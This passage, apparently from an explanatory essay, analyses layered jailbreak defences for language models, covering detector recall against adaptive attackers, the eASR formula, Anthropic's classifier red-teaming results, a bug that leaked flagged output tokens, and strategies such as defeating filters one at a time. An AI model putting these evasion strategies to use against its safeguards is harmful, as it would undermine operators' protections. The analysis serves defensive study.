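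If the service reveals which filter blocked a prompt, an attacker may be able to get past one filter at a time. Passing both would take about 17 attempts on average by trial and error (1/(0.2 × 0.3)), but only about 8 if the attacker could work on each filter separately (1/0.2 + 1/0.3). An operator can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever filter blocked the prompt.

Detectors have generally performed much worse against attackers who know how they work than against fixed attacks. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, attackers with full access to the model reduced the recall of existing detectors to close to zero, though MTK still caught 85% of the attacks aimed at it.

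That paper calculates the chance that an attack both elicits a harmful answer and evades detection as

eASR = ASR · (1 − TPR)

where ASR is the attack success rate without the detector and TPR is recall. The multiplication is correct if successful and failed attacks are equally likely to evade the detector. Otherwise, the result can be quite wrong. If half of all attacks worked on the model and MTK caught 85% of them all, the formula would give 7.5%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 15%. The attacker in this test searched for prompts that did both, which tends to push the true figure towards the upper end.

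The usual reply is that layers don't have to be perfect, because each one makes an attack take more effort. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which block a path unless their holes line up. In the example above, the second filter raises the average number of attempts from 5 to 17, though a patient attacker still succeeds.

Anthropic's tests provide some evidence for this. About 183 people attacked the 2025 prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and none got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. By the stricter of two standards, nobody got answers to more than six, even with all their attempts combined. The prototype's very high refusal rate must have contributed to these results.

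Four attacks on the later pair of classifiers got answers to every question with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gives, and they took 27 hours to find on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier achieved this, and it took 100 hours to find. The production version had one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. An estimated 1,736 hours of testing produced no attack that got answers to all eight questions. Some of the discovery times are the participants' own estimates, and the average covers only successful attacks, so it leaves out everyone who gave up.

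Disguising a prompt can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions in the form of two attacks that had evaded the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. An attacker who isn't an expert may not be able to tell which answers are wrong. Some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, so attackers have a reason to look for ones that preserve more of it.

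There is also some evidence from outside Anthropic, since suffix searches that always defeated a single probe often failed against Sentinel's combination of layers.

The extra effort required doesn't stop every attacker. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A mistake in the software around the classifiers also let participants in the 2025 test get up to 128 tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it. The difficulty of finding an attack no longer protects the operator once someone publishes one that works, because other users can then copy it with almost no effort until the operator retrains the filters.
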